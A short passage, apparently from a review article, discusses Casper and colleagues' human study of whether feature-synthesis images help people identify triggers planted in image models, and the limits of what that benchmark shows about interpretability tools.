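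Casper and colleagues prefer feature synthesis, which generates new images that trigger a chosen response and so doesn't depend on having the right pictures. In their own tests, 100 people per method looked at such images and tried to pick the planted trigger from eight options. With the best single method, they chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Those participants did not see attribution maps, so the test doesn't show that synthesis helps people more than maps do. Casper and colleagues also say that a poor result on their benchmark is not necessarily strong evidence against a tool. But planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults, so there is little reason to expect a tool that misses them to do better on real ones.
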